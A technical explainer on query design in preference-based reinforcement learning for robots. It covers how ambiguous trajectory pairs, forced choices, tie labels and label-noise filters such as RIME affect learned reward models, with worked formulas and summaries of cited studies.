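# Query design and label options for ambiguous robot trajectory comparisons

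## What does a trajectory comparison ask, and when can a rater not answer it?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores every step of behaviour. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, improves by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to compute the reward for these tasks from the robot's sensors, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

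A comparison requires much less of a person, called the rater, who watches two short video clips and says which shows the better attempt. Each clip shows a segment, a short stretch of the robot's states and actions, and the two segments make up a query, or pair. From many such answers, a program learns its own reward function, the reward model, which then stands in for the rater. Christiano and colleagues needed answers on less than 1% of the robot's experience, and their contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match training with the true reward.

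This design is still in use. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways to score robot behaviour, found the same pairwise question put to people, learned models and simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still treats the 2017 reward model as the standard architecture and applies it to 50-step segments. The method assumes that the rater has an answer, which is not true for some pairs.

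### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of segments out of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a rater. The third refits the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the new version back to the policy. Because the segments come from the robot's latest behaviour, the questions change during training, usually from clips of flailing to clips of competent attempts that differ in small ways.

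The reward model scores single steps, while the rater judges a whole segment. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each segment. This sum is the segment's return, written here as $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$. It then assumes that the chance of a rater preferring segment 1 depends only on the difference between the returns, $\Delta = \hat R_1 - \hat R_2$:

$$\hat P = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

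This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the returns are equal, $\hat P$ is 0.5. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The formula uses a single quantity, $\Delta$, to represent both how much better a segment is and how reliably people pick it. If raters split evenly on a pair, the model can fit this only by assigning the two segments equal returns, even if the raters split because they could not see the difference.

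### How an answer moves the reward model

Let $\mu$ be the share of the label that falls on segment 1: 1 if the rater preferred it, 0 if the rater preferred segment 2. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the rater chose:

$$L = -\mu \log \hat P - (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)$$

The slope of $\log \hat P$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $1-\hat P$, and the slope of $\log(1-\hat P)$ is $-\hat P$. Putting these in gives

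$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\mu(1-\hat P) + (1-\mu)\hat P = \hat P - \mu$$

So the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Training moves $\Delta$ in the opposite direction, and moves it more when the prediction was further from the label. Because a return is an unweighted sum of step rewards, training pushes the reward at every step in segment 1 equally, and at every step in segment 2 by the same amount in the opposite direction. One answer about 50 steps carries no information about which of them mattered, so the reward model has to learn this from many overlapping answers.

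Christiano and colleagues let the rater prefer either segment, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't be compared. A preference puts all of the label's mass on the chosen segment, and "equally good" splits it evenly between the two. If the rater couldn't compare the segments, they left the pair out of the database. The last column of the table shows the gradient for a pair in which the reward model already rates segment 1 higher.

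| Rater's answer | Stored label | Gradient on $\Delta$ | Gradient when $\hat P = 0.88$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 is better | $\mu = 1$ | $\hat P - 1$ | −0.12 |
| Segment 2 is better | $\mu = 0$ | $\hat P$ | +0.88 |
| Equally good | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\hat P - 0.5$ | +0.38 |
| Unable to compare | no record | none | none |

A positive gradient lowers $\Delta$. The label "equally good" therefore moves the two returns closer together, whereas "unable to compare" leaves the reward model unchanged.

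Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in their 2017 system by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. This helps mainly where the reward model is confident. At $\Delta = 5$, an answer that contradicts the model produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99 under the plain loss and only about 0.11 under the adjusted one. At $\Delta = 0$, the magnitude drops only from 0.50 to 0.45. An accidental wrong answer on an easy pair therefore does little harm, but a guess on a pair that the model scores alike counts nearly as much as a considered judgement.

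Later systems differ in the answers they accept. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing pairs that people can tell apart, accepts only a preference for one segment or the other. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team for robots that learn from a fixed dataset, adds a "cannot compare" answer and leaves those pairs out of reward learning. According to *CLARIFY*, LiRE, an earlier baseline, instead assigns a label of 0.5 to pairs with a very small reward difference. The same close pair can therefore be recorded as a preference, recorded as a tie or left out of reward learning, depending on the system.

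### Four kinds of ambiguity

A rater comparing two clips of a robot arm that has to open a drawer may hesitate for at least four reasons.

In a near-identical pair, the rater cannot see the difference between the clips. Both show the gripper moving towards the handle along almost the same path. In one, it ends a few millimetres closer, and the true returns differ slightly.

In an equal-value pair, the rater readily sees how the two trajectories differ but has no preference between them. For example, the gripper might approach the handle from the left in one clip and from above in the other, but grasp it at the same moment in both. "Equally good" is a complete and accurate answer for such a pair.

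In a trade-off pair, each clip is better on a different criterion. For example, one clip shows the arm pulling the drawer fully open but slamming it against the stop, and the other shows it opening the drawer gently but only halfway. The rater can see everything relevant and still have no overall ranking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the same problem when the rater is a vision-language model, a model that reads images and text. When control of the object conflicts with closeness to the goal, the label depends on which the judge values more. To test the effect of label quality, the researchers replaced the model with a program that compares the state of the object first, and considers the gripper's distance from the handle only if the object is in the same state in both images.

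An unclear clip shows too little for the rater to compare the two attempts. For example, the arm's elbow may hide the handle from the camera, or the clip may stop just before the fingers close. The attempts may still differ greatly, since one may have succeeded and the other failed.

These kinds of ambiguity depend on who the rater is and what the screen shows, as well as on the trajectories themselves. A second camera view can make a near-identical pair easy to compare, and a rater who has been told that slamming is unacceptable no longer faces a trade-off. The kinds can also overlap, as when a pair involves a trade-off but the clip is too short to show how badly the drawer slammed.

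The label does not record why the rater could not choose. With $\mu = 0.5$, training pulls the two returns together. This is right for an equal-value pair and usually about right for a near-identical pair, though a few millimetres sometimes decide whether a grip holds. For a trade-off pair, the same label fixes a rate of exchange between a gentle motion and an open drawer that the rater may never have endorsed. For an unclear clip, it records an equality even though the rater had no opinion. Other interfaces also hide the reason. A forced choice turns all four kinds of pair into labels that look like firm preferences, and a skip leaves the same gap for each. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot recover the reason afterwards because it uses only $\Delta$.

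Simulated raters represent even fewer kinds of ambiguity. A scripted teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function, typically treats a pair as ambiguous when the two returns are close. The one in *S-EPOA* then answers at random, and the one in *CLARIFY* skips the pair. A hidden detail, such as a handle behind an elbow, doesn't affect either program's answer, and a trade-off pair counts as ambiguous only if the two returns are nearly equal.

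### How well people judge close pairs

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most research on human preferences in robotics uses a known reward function in place of people, because people cost too much. *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* did test human raters, showing them pairs of trajectories with a known difference in true return and counting how often their answers agreed with the true reward.

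| | *S-EPOA* | *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | cheetah run, walker run, quadruped walk, quadruped run | dial-turn and hammer (robot arm), walker walk |
| Return differences | 500, 100 and 10 | 300, 100 and 10 for the arm; 30, 10 and 1 for the walker |
| Labels | 60 for each difference | 20 for each difference, over 3 random seeds |
| Raters | the authors | the authors |
| Answers allowed | one segment or the other | one segment, the other, or skip |
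| As the difference shrinks | agreement with the true reward falls | the share of pairs answered falls, and so does accuracy |

Both papers show these rates as bars without printing the values, so readers can learn little from them beyond the direction of the trend. Exact values would add little because the samples are small. If raters agree with the true reward on 75% of 60 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points; with 20 pairs it is about 19. The raters also knew the tasks well and had designed the study around the effect. Contractors who see a robot for the first time might do worse.

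A separate test in *CLARIFY* gives some idea of the size of the problem. In each of three runs, the authors labelled 100 walker pairs that an older method had picked because several reward models disagreed most on them. They gave a preference on 53% of the pairs and agreed with the true reward on 67%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Raters in *S-EPOA* had to choose, so all their errors on close pairs could have been conscious guesses. Raters in *CLARIFY* could skip, but their accuracy on close pairs still fell. Some of their wrong answers must have come from people who believed they had seen a difference, and a skip button doesn't remove those errors, though it does remove some of the guesses.

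It is less clear which kind of ambiguity these tests measured. *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* both give raters instructions that work as ordered checklists. For the walker in *S-EPOA*, standing upright comes first, then speed, then distance covered. For the hammer in *CLARIFY*, the rater looks at the position of the hammerhead, then the grip, then the hammer's orientation. A list like this settles most trade-offs for the rater, so the results show little about how people weigh speed against posture on their own. The list can also create errors. A numerical reward combines its components into one total, so a rater who sees everything and follows the list faithfully can still pick the segment with the lower total. Such conflicts should be most common where the totals are close.

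The return differences in *S-EPOA* presumably refer to the full trajectories from which the clips came, as they do for the scripted teacher in the same paper. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots whose rewards never exceed 1 per step, so two 50-step clips cannot differ by 500. If the differences do cover full trajectories, the raters saw a second and a half of each run, but their answers were checked against the whole run. Some of the "errors" are then unclear clips, where the rater correctly judged what was on the screen but the rest of the run went the other way. The walker differences in *CLARIFY*, at 30 and below, are small enough to fit within a single clip.

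Return difference is an indirect measure of what a person can see, since two segments with nearly equal returns may look alike or completely different. *DAPPER* (2025) sorts pairs by a measure of how distinguishable the behaviour is. It lets raters answer "indistinguishable" and counts a preference as correct if it picks the behaviour closer to a set target. When participants expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the distance exceeded 0.3. These results are more encouraging than those from *CLARIFY*, though the task was easier in one respect because raters had a single target to look for and no competing criteria.

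All these tests treat the true reward as the right answer, which is open to dispute. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between segments with each segment's return displayed above it, as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Five volunteers is a small sample, but the observation fits an older result. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that people's choices follow differences in regret more closely than differences in summed reward. Regret measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. A gripper that starts far from the handle and heads straight for it may collect less reward than one that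 starts beside the handle and drifts away, and a sensible rater may still prefer it. Segments in preference learning generally start from different states. Some of the disagreement on close pairs may therefore arise because people are answering a somewhat different question from the one the scoring assumes.

A reward model can be a poor target for a planner, a program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, even when raters are nearly always right on the pairs they decide. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of decided pairs and produced the most accurate reward model on held-out data, yet that model was the worst target for a planner. The paper traces the failure to the pairs that people could not tell apart. When the reward model was trained on every pair in its true order, a planner that searched hard opened a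 drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when 55 random pairs were missing. When the model was trained only on the pairs that people had decided, all in their true order, the planner never opened the drawer. The experiment is small, with ten runs on one task, but correcting the labels did not help, which points to the missing pairs as the cause.

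## What happens when the rater has to pick one?

A forced-choice interface accepts only two answers, so a rater who cannot judge a pair has to guess. For example, *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) showed ten people pairs of robot-arm videos and gave them no way to call a tie.

### From one guess to many

Suppose the reward model gives two drawer clips the same return, so that $\hat P = 0.5$. If the rater guesses the first clip, the gradient is −0.5, and if the rater guesses the second, it is +0.5. Either guess pushes the returns apart, whereas an equal label would have left them unchanged. The loss for a firm label keeps falling as the gap between the returns grows, so each further pass over the same answer widens the gap a little more unless other answers counteract this.

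If many raters guess without favoring either clip, half of the labels are 1 and half are 0. The average gradient is then $\hat P - 0.5$, the same as with an equal label, but guessing adds variance. The average of $n$ guesses typically differs from 0.5 by $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.16 for ten guesses. Ten guesses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a reward model fitted to a 7–3 split learns a return gap of 0.85 between clips that nobody could tell apart.

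Most systems ask about each pair only once, so guesses have to cancel out across similar pairs. This requires enough similar pairs and a reward model that doesn't memorise each answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows theoretically that if answers are right on average, allowing ties and graded preferences lowers the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. Forcing raters to guess therefore makes noise easier to fit, even when the guesses are fair.

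### When raters guess the same way

People who have to choose may look for something to choose by. Suppose that on unclear drawer pairs they pick the clip with the faster arm 70% of the time, though speed has nothing to do with the task. The expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the same 70%:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

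The reward model now gives faster motion a higher reward. If the rater were guessing at random, ten answers could produce the same gap by chance, but more answers would shrink it towards zero. Here, more answers only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. That gap is a bonus of 0.017 per step over a 50-step segment, so a policy that moves fast throughout a 500-step episode receives an extra 8.5 in reward.

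Clear pairs do little to correct this, even if raters ignore speed when they judge them. If two clips' true returns differ by 5, the model predicts the right answer with probability 0.993. Adding or subtracting the speed bonus moves that probability to 0.997 or 0.984, which barely changes the loss. What the model learns about speed therefore depends largely on the unclear pairs.

Designers often randomise which clip appears on the left, which turns a position bias into ordinary noise. If an unsure rater picks the left clip 70% of the time and each clip spends half its showings there, each clip wins $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 50\%$ of the time. Randomising doesn't remove the bias towards the fast arm, which still wins 70% of the time because it is fast on either side of the screen.

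### Filtering labels by their loss

Another approach is to allow some wrong labels and look for them during training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels using the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A wrong label should therefore have a high loss. For a firm preference, the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gives the right answer at least a 90% chance on every pair, correct labels have losses of at most 0.11 and wrong labels have losses of at least 2.3.

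At each update, RIME trains on the labels whose loss is below a moving threshold. If a label's loss is above 6.9, meaning the model gave the rater's choice less than one chance in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves the remaining labels out of that update. The threshold starts high and falls over time, but it is set higher when losses vary widely, because unfamiliar behaviour also produces high losses. To avoid filtering with a randomly initialised model, RIME first trains the reward model to predict a score for novel behaviour.

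This works well against random errors. Cheng and colleagues used a scripted teacher that reversed 30% of its answers at random, following the error-making teacher in B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. RIME reached a return of 741 on a walking task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, the widely used method on which it builds. On a button-pressing task, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. RIME also did better than PEBBLE when people gave the answers. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 answers to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME. However, RIME failed on the running task when 40% of answers were randomly reversed, and on the walking task when 45% were, even with ten times as many labels.

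This filter does not remove a forced guess on a pair that the model rates equal. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whichever clip the rater picks, which is below the thresholds RIME settled at, 0.97 on the walking task and 0.71 on button pressing.

The filter can keep errors that follow a feature and drop correct answers. Suppose the model has learned to predict the raters who favour the fast arm 70% of the time. A label that agrees with their bias has a loss of 0.36, and one that goes against it has a loss of 1.20. At either of those thresholds, the filter keeps the first kind and drops the second. The remaining labels all favour speed, so the next update widens the gap beyond 0.85. This calculation uses RIME's published settings, and the threshold in a real run would also depend on the other labels. But the underlying problem is general, because a consistent bias is the sort of broad pattern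 that a network learns early. The filter would also turn a genuine 70% preference into a unanimous one.

### Experiments with feature-dependent errors

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors of this kind. The paper calls an error feature-dependent if its probability varies with what the two trajectories contain. The scripted teachers reversed 10% to 40% of the labels, using different methods to choose which ones.

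| Type of noise | Labels that the teacher gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Uniform | any label, with the same probability |
| Similarity | mostly pairs whose trajectories are close, measured directly or after a neural network has compressed them |
| Feature magnitude | pairs picked out by differences in joint torque or, for robot arms, in hand movement |
| Margin | pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest returns |
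| Hybrid | pairs that rank high on margin combined with similarity or magnitude |
| Adversarial | pairs where the wrong answer is closest to the reward model's own prediction |

The tasks were walking, running and four-legged walking in simulation, plus three robot-arm tasks (hammering, sweeping a ball into a hole and pressing a button). In separate runs, a vision-language model acted as the teacher.

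The clearest failures were on cheetah run, a running task. The table shows mean final returns over five runs for RIME and for PEBBLE and RUNE, two methods that don't try to detect wrong labels. RUNE is related to PEBBLE but explores more where its reward models disagree.

| Noise on cheetah run | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 30% | 473 | 466 | 456 |
| Margin, 30% | 182 | 322 | 413 |
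| Similarity and margin, 30% | 295 | 514 | 353 |
| Uniform, 40% | 309 | 234 | 296 |
| Margin, 40% | 2 | 188 | 211 |
| Similarity and margin, 40% | 0 | 280 | 240 |

Under uniform noise, the three methods did about equally well at a 30% error rate, and RIME was slightly ahead at 40%. When the errors fell on pairs that the reward model scored alike, RIME did far worse than the other two, and at 40% it learned almost nothing. Standard deviations of around 100 are common in these results, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but RIME's collapse at 40% is too large for that.

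The result does not fully carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues report that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases on cheetah run, 63% on walking and 56% on four-legged walking. If the four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so the last two figures are better than chance for RIME. RIME had also shown no advantage on cheetah run in Cheng and colleagues' own results, where it scored 602 against PEBBLE's 605, averaged over five rates of random error. On the walking task, even the adversarial errors, which were designed to get past the filter, hurt RIME less than uniform ones did, so passing the filter does not by itself make an error harmful.

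How much harm an error does also depends on what the confused trajectories have in common. In direct tests, similarity noise did fairly little harm on walking and running tasks. Li and colleagues explain that similar trajectories usually earn similar rewards, so ranking them the wrong way round does little harm. Their results with a vision-language teacher support this. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a small model got 46% of its answers wrong, mostly on images that looked alike, and the policy still learned reasonably well. With uniform errors at the same rate, it failed completely. On the robot arm's hammering task, similarity noise did more harm than uniform noise, perhaps because a few millimetres can decide whether the hammer hits the nail. With 10% of the labels wrong, RIME's mean return was 1,378 under similarity noise and 4,058 under uniform noise.

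These teachers make worse errors than a person who guesses. A guess is right half the time, so a rater would have to guess on 40% of the pairs to get 20% of the labels wrong. The margin teacher reverses the label on every pair in its chosen group, which guessing would not do. It behaves more like raters who share a wrong belief, so the experiment is better evidence about bias than about indecision. Li and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs on which errors were likely, but this assumes that the designer already knows what kind of mistake the teacher makes.

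### The case for forced choice

There are still good reasons to force a choice. A rater who can press "equally good" or "skip" may do so to save effort, and two careful raters may disagree about how small a difference has to be before it counts as none. Without those buttons, everyone has to look for a difference, and weak preferences show up in the totals. If 60% of people pick the drawer clip with the gentler grip, the reward model learns a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If they had all called the clips equal, it would not have learned that people prefer the gentler grip. Perception researchers use forced choice for a similar reason, since people often do better than chance on differences they don't think they can see.

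A forced answer also keeps the pair in the training data. This could matter for a planner, because leaving out the undecided pairs ruined the result in the drawer experiment in *Goodhart in the Planner*. But that experiment restored the pairs in their true order, and a rater's guesses would put many of them in the wrong order.

Detecting a weak preference takes many answers. Distinguishing a 60–40 split from an even one, with a 95% margin of error, takes about 100 answers to the same question, and a 70–30 split takes about 25. The 700 answers that Christiano and colleagues collected for a robot task would cover seven pairs at 100 answers each, or 28 pairs at 25 each. Pooling answers across similar pairs reduces the number needed for each pair, provided the reward model treats the pairs as similar. Pooling answers across raters also helps, but Cheng and colleagues trained on each student's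 answers separately, so one student's guesses could not offset another's.

The guesses must also be free of shared bias, and data on human errors give some reason to doubt that they are. Error rates vary widely between tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5–10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen and found that 60% contradicted the task reward in one dataset and 55% in another. Unbiased guessing on every pair would give 50%. Each dataset has only 100 pairs (*Similarity as Reward Alignment*, 2025), so 55% is consistent with random guessing and 60% is borderline. The labellers were experts working from set criteria, and they may have rewarded something that the task reward did not. Collecting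 more labels from them would show whether the excess over 50% is real, but not whether it came from a bias on unclear pairs or from a different view of the task.

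## What does an "equally good" answer teach the reward model?

An "equally good" button spares raters from guessing when two clips look even to them. With the usual label of $\mu = 0.5$, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\hat P)$$

If the reward model predicts a gap of 2 between the returns, the loss is about 1.13 and the gradient is 0.38, so training narrows the gap. The gradient is zero at a gap of 0, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69. Because this minimum is above zero, a dataset full of ties has a high loss even when the model fits it perfectly. The gradient grows with the gap but stays below 0.5, and at a gap of 5 it is 0.49.

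A rater who presses the button is therefore claiming that the two segments earn the same total reward. Whether this claim helps depends on the kind of pair.

An "equally good" answer helps most with equal-value pairs. If the reward model scores a gripper approaching from the left 2 points above one approaching from above, the answer corrects that mistake and teaches the model that the direction of approach doesn't matter. The answer teaches little with near-identical pairs. Both clips contain almost the same states and actions, so the model usually predicts almost the same return for them already, and when the predicted returns differ by 0.1, the gradient is only 0.025.

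When a pair involves a trade-off, an "equally good" answer is no basis for treating the two returns as equal. Suppose a reward model scores a drawer by how far it opens, up to 1 point for fully open, and adds a bonus for gentle motion. A rater compares a drawer slammed fully open with one opened gently halfway, can't decide, and presses "equally good". The two returns are equal only if the bonus is 0.5. With that bonus, the model scores a drawer opened gently to 60% at 1.1 points, higher than the 1 point for a drawer slammed fully open. The rater never compared those two and might well disagree with that ranking.

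An "equally good" answer can do more damage when the clips are unclear. If the robot's elbow hides a successful grasp in one clip and a failed grasp in the other, the answer trains the reward model to predict more similar returns for success and failure.

### Ties as a third answer

The Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities to only two answers, so a 0.5 label represents "equally good" without giving it a probability of its own. *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments* (Rao and Kupper, 1967) extended the model to include ties, and *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments* (Davidson, 1970) proposed an alternative.

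*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which adapts both models for training language models, explains how they differ. Rao and Kupper shift the Bradley-Terry curve so that a segment needs a larger lead to win, and they assign the remaining probability to a tie. Davidson starts from a rule that the odds of one segment beating the other should depend only on their own strengths, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities (the square root of their product).

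In robotics, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" answer to trajectory comparisons. They built on Krishnan's *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models* (1977) and used a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference that a person can perceive. With $\Delta$ as the difference in returns, the probabilities of the three answers are

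$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}}, \qquad P_{\text{equal}} = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P_1P_2$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting $\delta = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. Algebraically, this is Rao and Kupper's model with a shift of $\delta$. The table shows the model's values for $\delta = 1$, which Bıyık and colleagues used in their main simulations. Its last two columns compare how strongly a tie pulls the returns together under this model and under a 0.5 label.

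| Gap $\Delta$ | Segment 1 better | About equal | Segment 2 better | Gradient of a tie, $P_1 - P_2$ | Gradient of a 0.5 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The threshold is probabilistic. When the gap equals $\delta$, the rater picks the better segment half the time. When two segments have identical returns, the rater still states a preference 54% of the time. For the rater to call such pairs equal 90% of the time, $\delta$ would have to be about 2.9.

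The table also shows that ties still pull the returns together when they have their own probability. At a gap of 2, the pull is nearly twice as strong as with a 0.5 label. Firm preferences have a stronger effect too, because the rater could have called a tie but didn't. At a gap of 0, a preference produces a gradient of magnitude 0.73, compared with 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry model.

The practical advantage of the threshold model is that $\delta$ can be estimated from the answers. With a 0.5 label for ties, the average loss is the same whether ten raters all call a pair equal or five choose each clip. The threshold model separates these cases, because the estimate of $\delta$ is large when ties are frequent and contradictions are few, and small when the reverse is true. But the model still treats every tie as evidence of a small difference in value, so it handles ties caused by a trade-off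 or a hidden grasp no better than the 0.5 label does.

The two families of model also make different predictions about whether a tie button makes the remaining answers more accurate. In a forced choice with a gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of answers will be right. Under the threshold model with $\delta = 1$, 94% of the firm preferences are right, because ties replace a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Davidson's model fixes the odds between the two segments, so ties replace the same share of right and wrong answers, and accuracy stays at 88%. Showing people the same pairs with and without the button could help determine which model fits their answers better.

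### Simulated users with an "About Equal" button

Bıyık and colleagues tested the "About Equal" option on four simulated systems: a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles, and a simple linear system. Their program learned the weights of a reward function built from a few chosen features. They simulated 100 users, each with a randomly drawn set of weights. When "About Equal" was available, these users gave fewer wrong answers and the program learned faster.

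The drop in wrong answers is mostly built into the simulation, because the simulated users answered according to the formulas above. For a pair with a gap of 1, adding the "equally good" option cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 27% to 12%. It also cuts the chance of a right answer from 73% to 50%, so the faster learning is the more informative result. Either the fewer errors or the information in the ties could explain it.

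In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by keeping the button but having the program ignore every "About Equal" answer and remove the pair from its pool of questions. Learning slowed for the car, the tossing robot and the Fetch arm but hardly changed for the linear system, so the ties themselves were useful in three of the four cases. In another appendix, each user had a different threshold between 0 and 2, which the program had to infer. It learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but still faster than with forced choices.

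These conditions were favourable because the program knew the form of the rule that produced the ties, and every tie reflected a comparison of total reward rather than another cause, such as an obstacle hiding the gripper. People in the paper's user study had to choose one trajectory, so the study provides no evidence on how people use the "About Equal" button. Five years later, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also trained with a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, listed human-labelled datasets with ties as future work.

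### Multi-Type Preference Learning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, object that the standard preference formula cannot handle ties. This is true in the sense that it gives them no probability, although a 0.5 label does have its minimum at equal returns. Their method, MTPL, keeps the cross-entropy loss for firm preferences and gives ties a squared-error loss:

$$L_{\text{equal}} = (\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)^2$$

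Like the loss for a 0.5 label, this loss is lowest when the gap is zero, but its gradient, $2\Delta$, keeps growing with the gap. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues multiplied the tie loss by 0.05, which makes the gradient 0.2 at a gap of 2 and 1.0 at a gap of 10. Training also requires firm preferences, because a reward model that scores every step the same fits all the ties perfectly.

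Liu and colleagues added MTPL to PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and SeqRank and tested each method on ten simulated tasks. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well it helps the robot estimate future reward, and SeqRank infers extra preferences from chains of answers. A scripted teacher labeled a pair equal when the true returns were close. Average return was higher with MTPL in all 40 combinations of task and method.

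The headline percentage gains are large because some baselines scored near zero. The average improvement on one task, moving a ball to a target, was 40,490%. PEBBLE's score rose from 1.25 to 677, compared with 897 for a robot trained on the true reward, so the improvement is real. On a hopping task, the average improvement was 3,188%, but PEBBLE's score rose only from 0.17 to 20, compared with 254 for training on the true reward, so the robot still hadn't learned to hop well. On the other eight tasks, the average improvement was 27%.

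Many individual differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs of each experiment, but a gain in all 40 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gains is less certain, because the weight on the tie loss differed from 0.05 in six combinations, and if Liu and colleagues chose those weights by looking at the final returns, that would have inflated the results. With MTPL, the learned reward correlated less well with the true reward in seven combinations.

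Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether MTPL's baselines discarded ties or trained on them as 0.5 labels, though they write that earlier methods largely ignored ties. If the baselines discarded them, the experiment shows that ties contain useful information. If they used 0.5 labels, part of the gain could come from giving ties less influence. On the ball task, fewer than 20 of the 400 answers were firm preferences. With 0.5 labels and a single average over all answers, those preferences would account for less than 5% of the terms in the loss. MTPL averages preferences and ties separately and weights them 1 and 0.05, so a large number of ties doesn't reduce the influence of the few preferences.

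The experiment covers ties that are true by construction. Liu and colleagues give the example of two balls that follow different paths and both miss the target. Each earns a true return of zero, but the reward model had scored them differently. Because the two are equal in value, pulling their predicted returns together is the right correction.

### Ties between real robots

Large comparisons of robot policies now collect ties from people, though their purpose is to rank the policies, not to train a reward model. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities run two unnamed policies on the same task, score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, and say which they preferred. The ranking method in the paper's appendix handles ties with Davidson's extension, while the simpler methods used for comparison count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

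Recording a tie whenever two policies make equal progress would erase preferences for smoother or more direct motion. In *RoboArena*, evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score and still clearly preferred one. In one case, both policies finished the task, but one dropped the object and had to pick it up again. Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, including cases where the evaluator preferred the policy with less progress.

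Equal progress can be common. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, with "tie" as one of three answers. Of these, 901 were between a general-purpose AI model and a vision-language-action policy, a model trained to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The two made equal progress in 242 of the 901, or 27%. That figure measures equal progress, not how often evaluators pressed "tie", and the *RoboArena* results suggest that evaluators would have had a preference in some of those cases.

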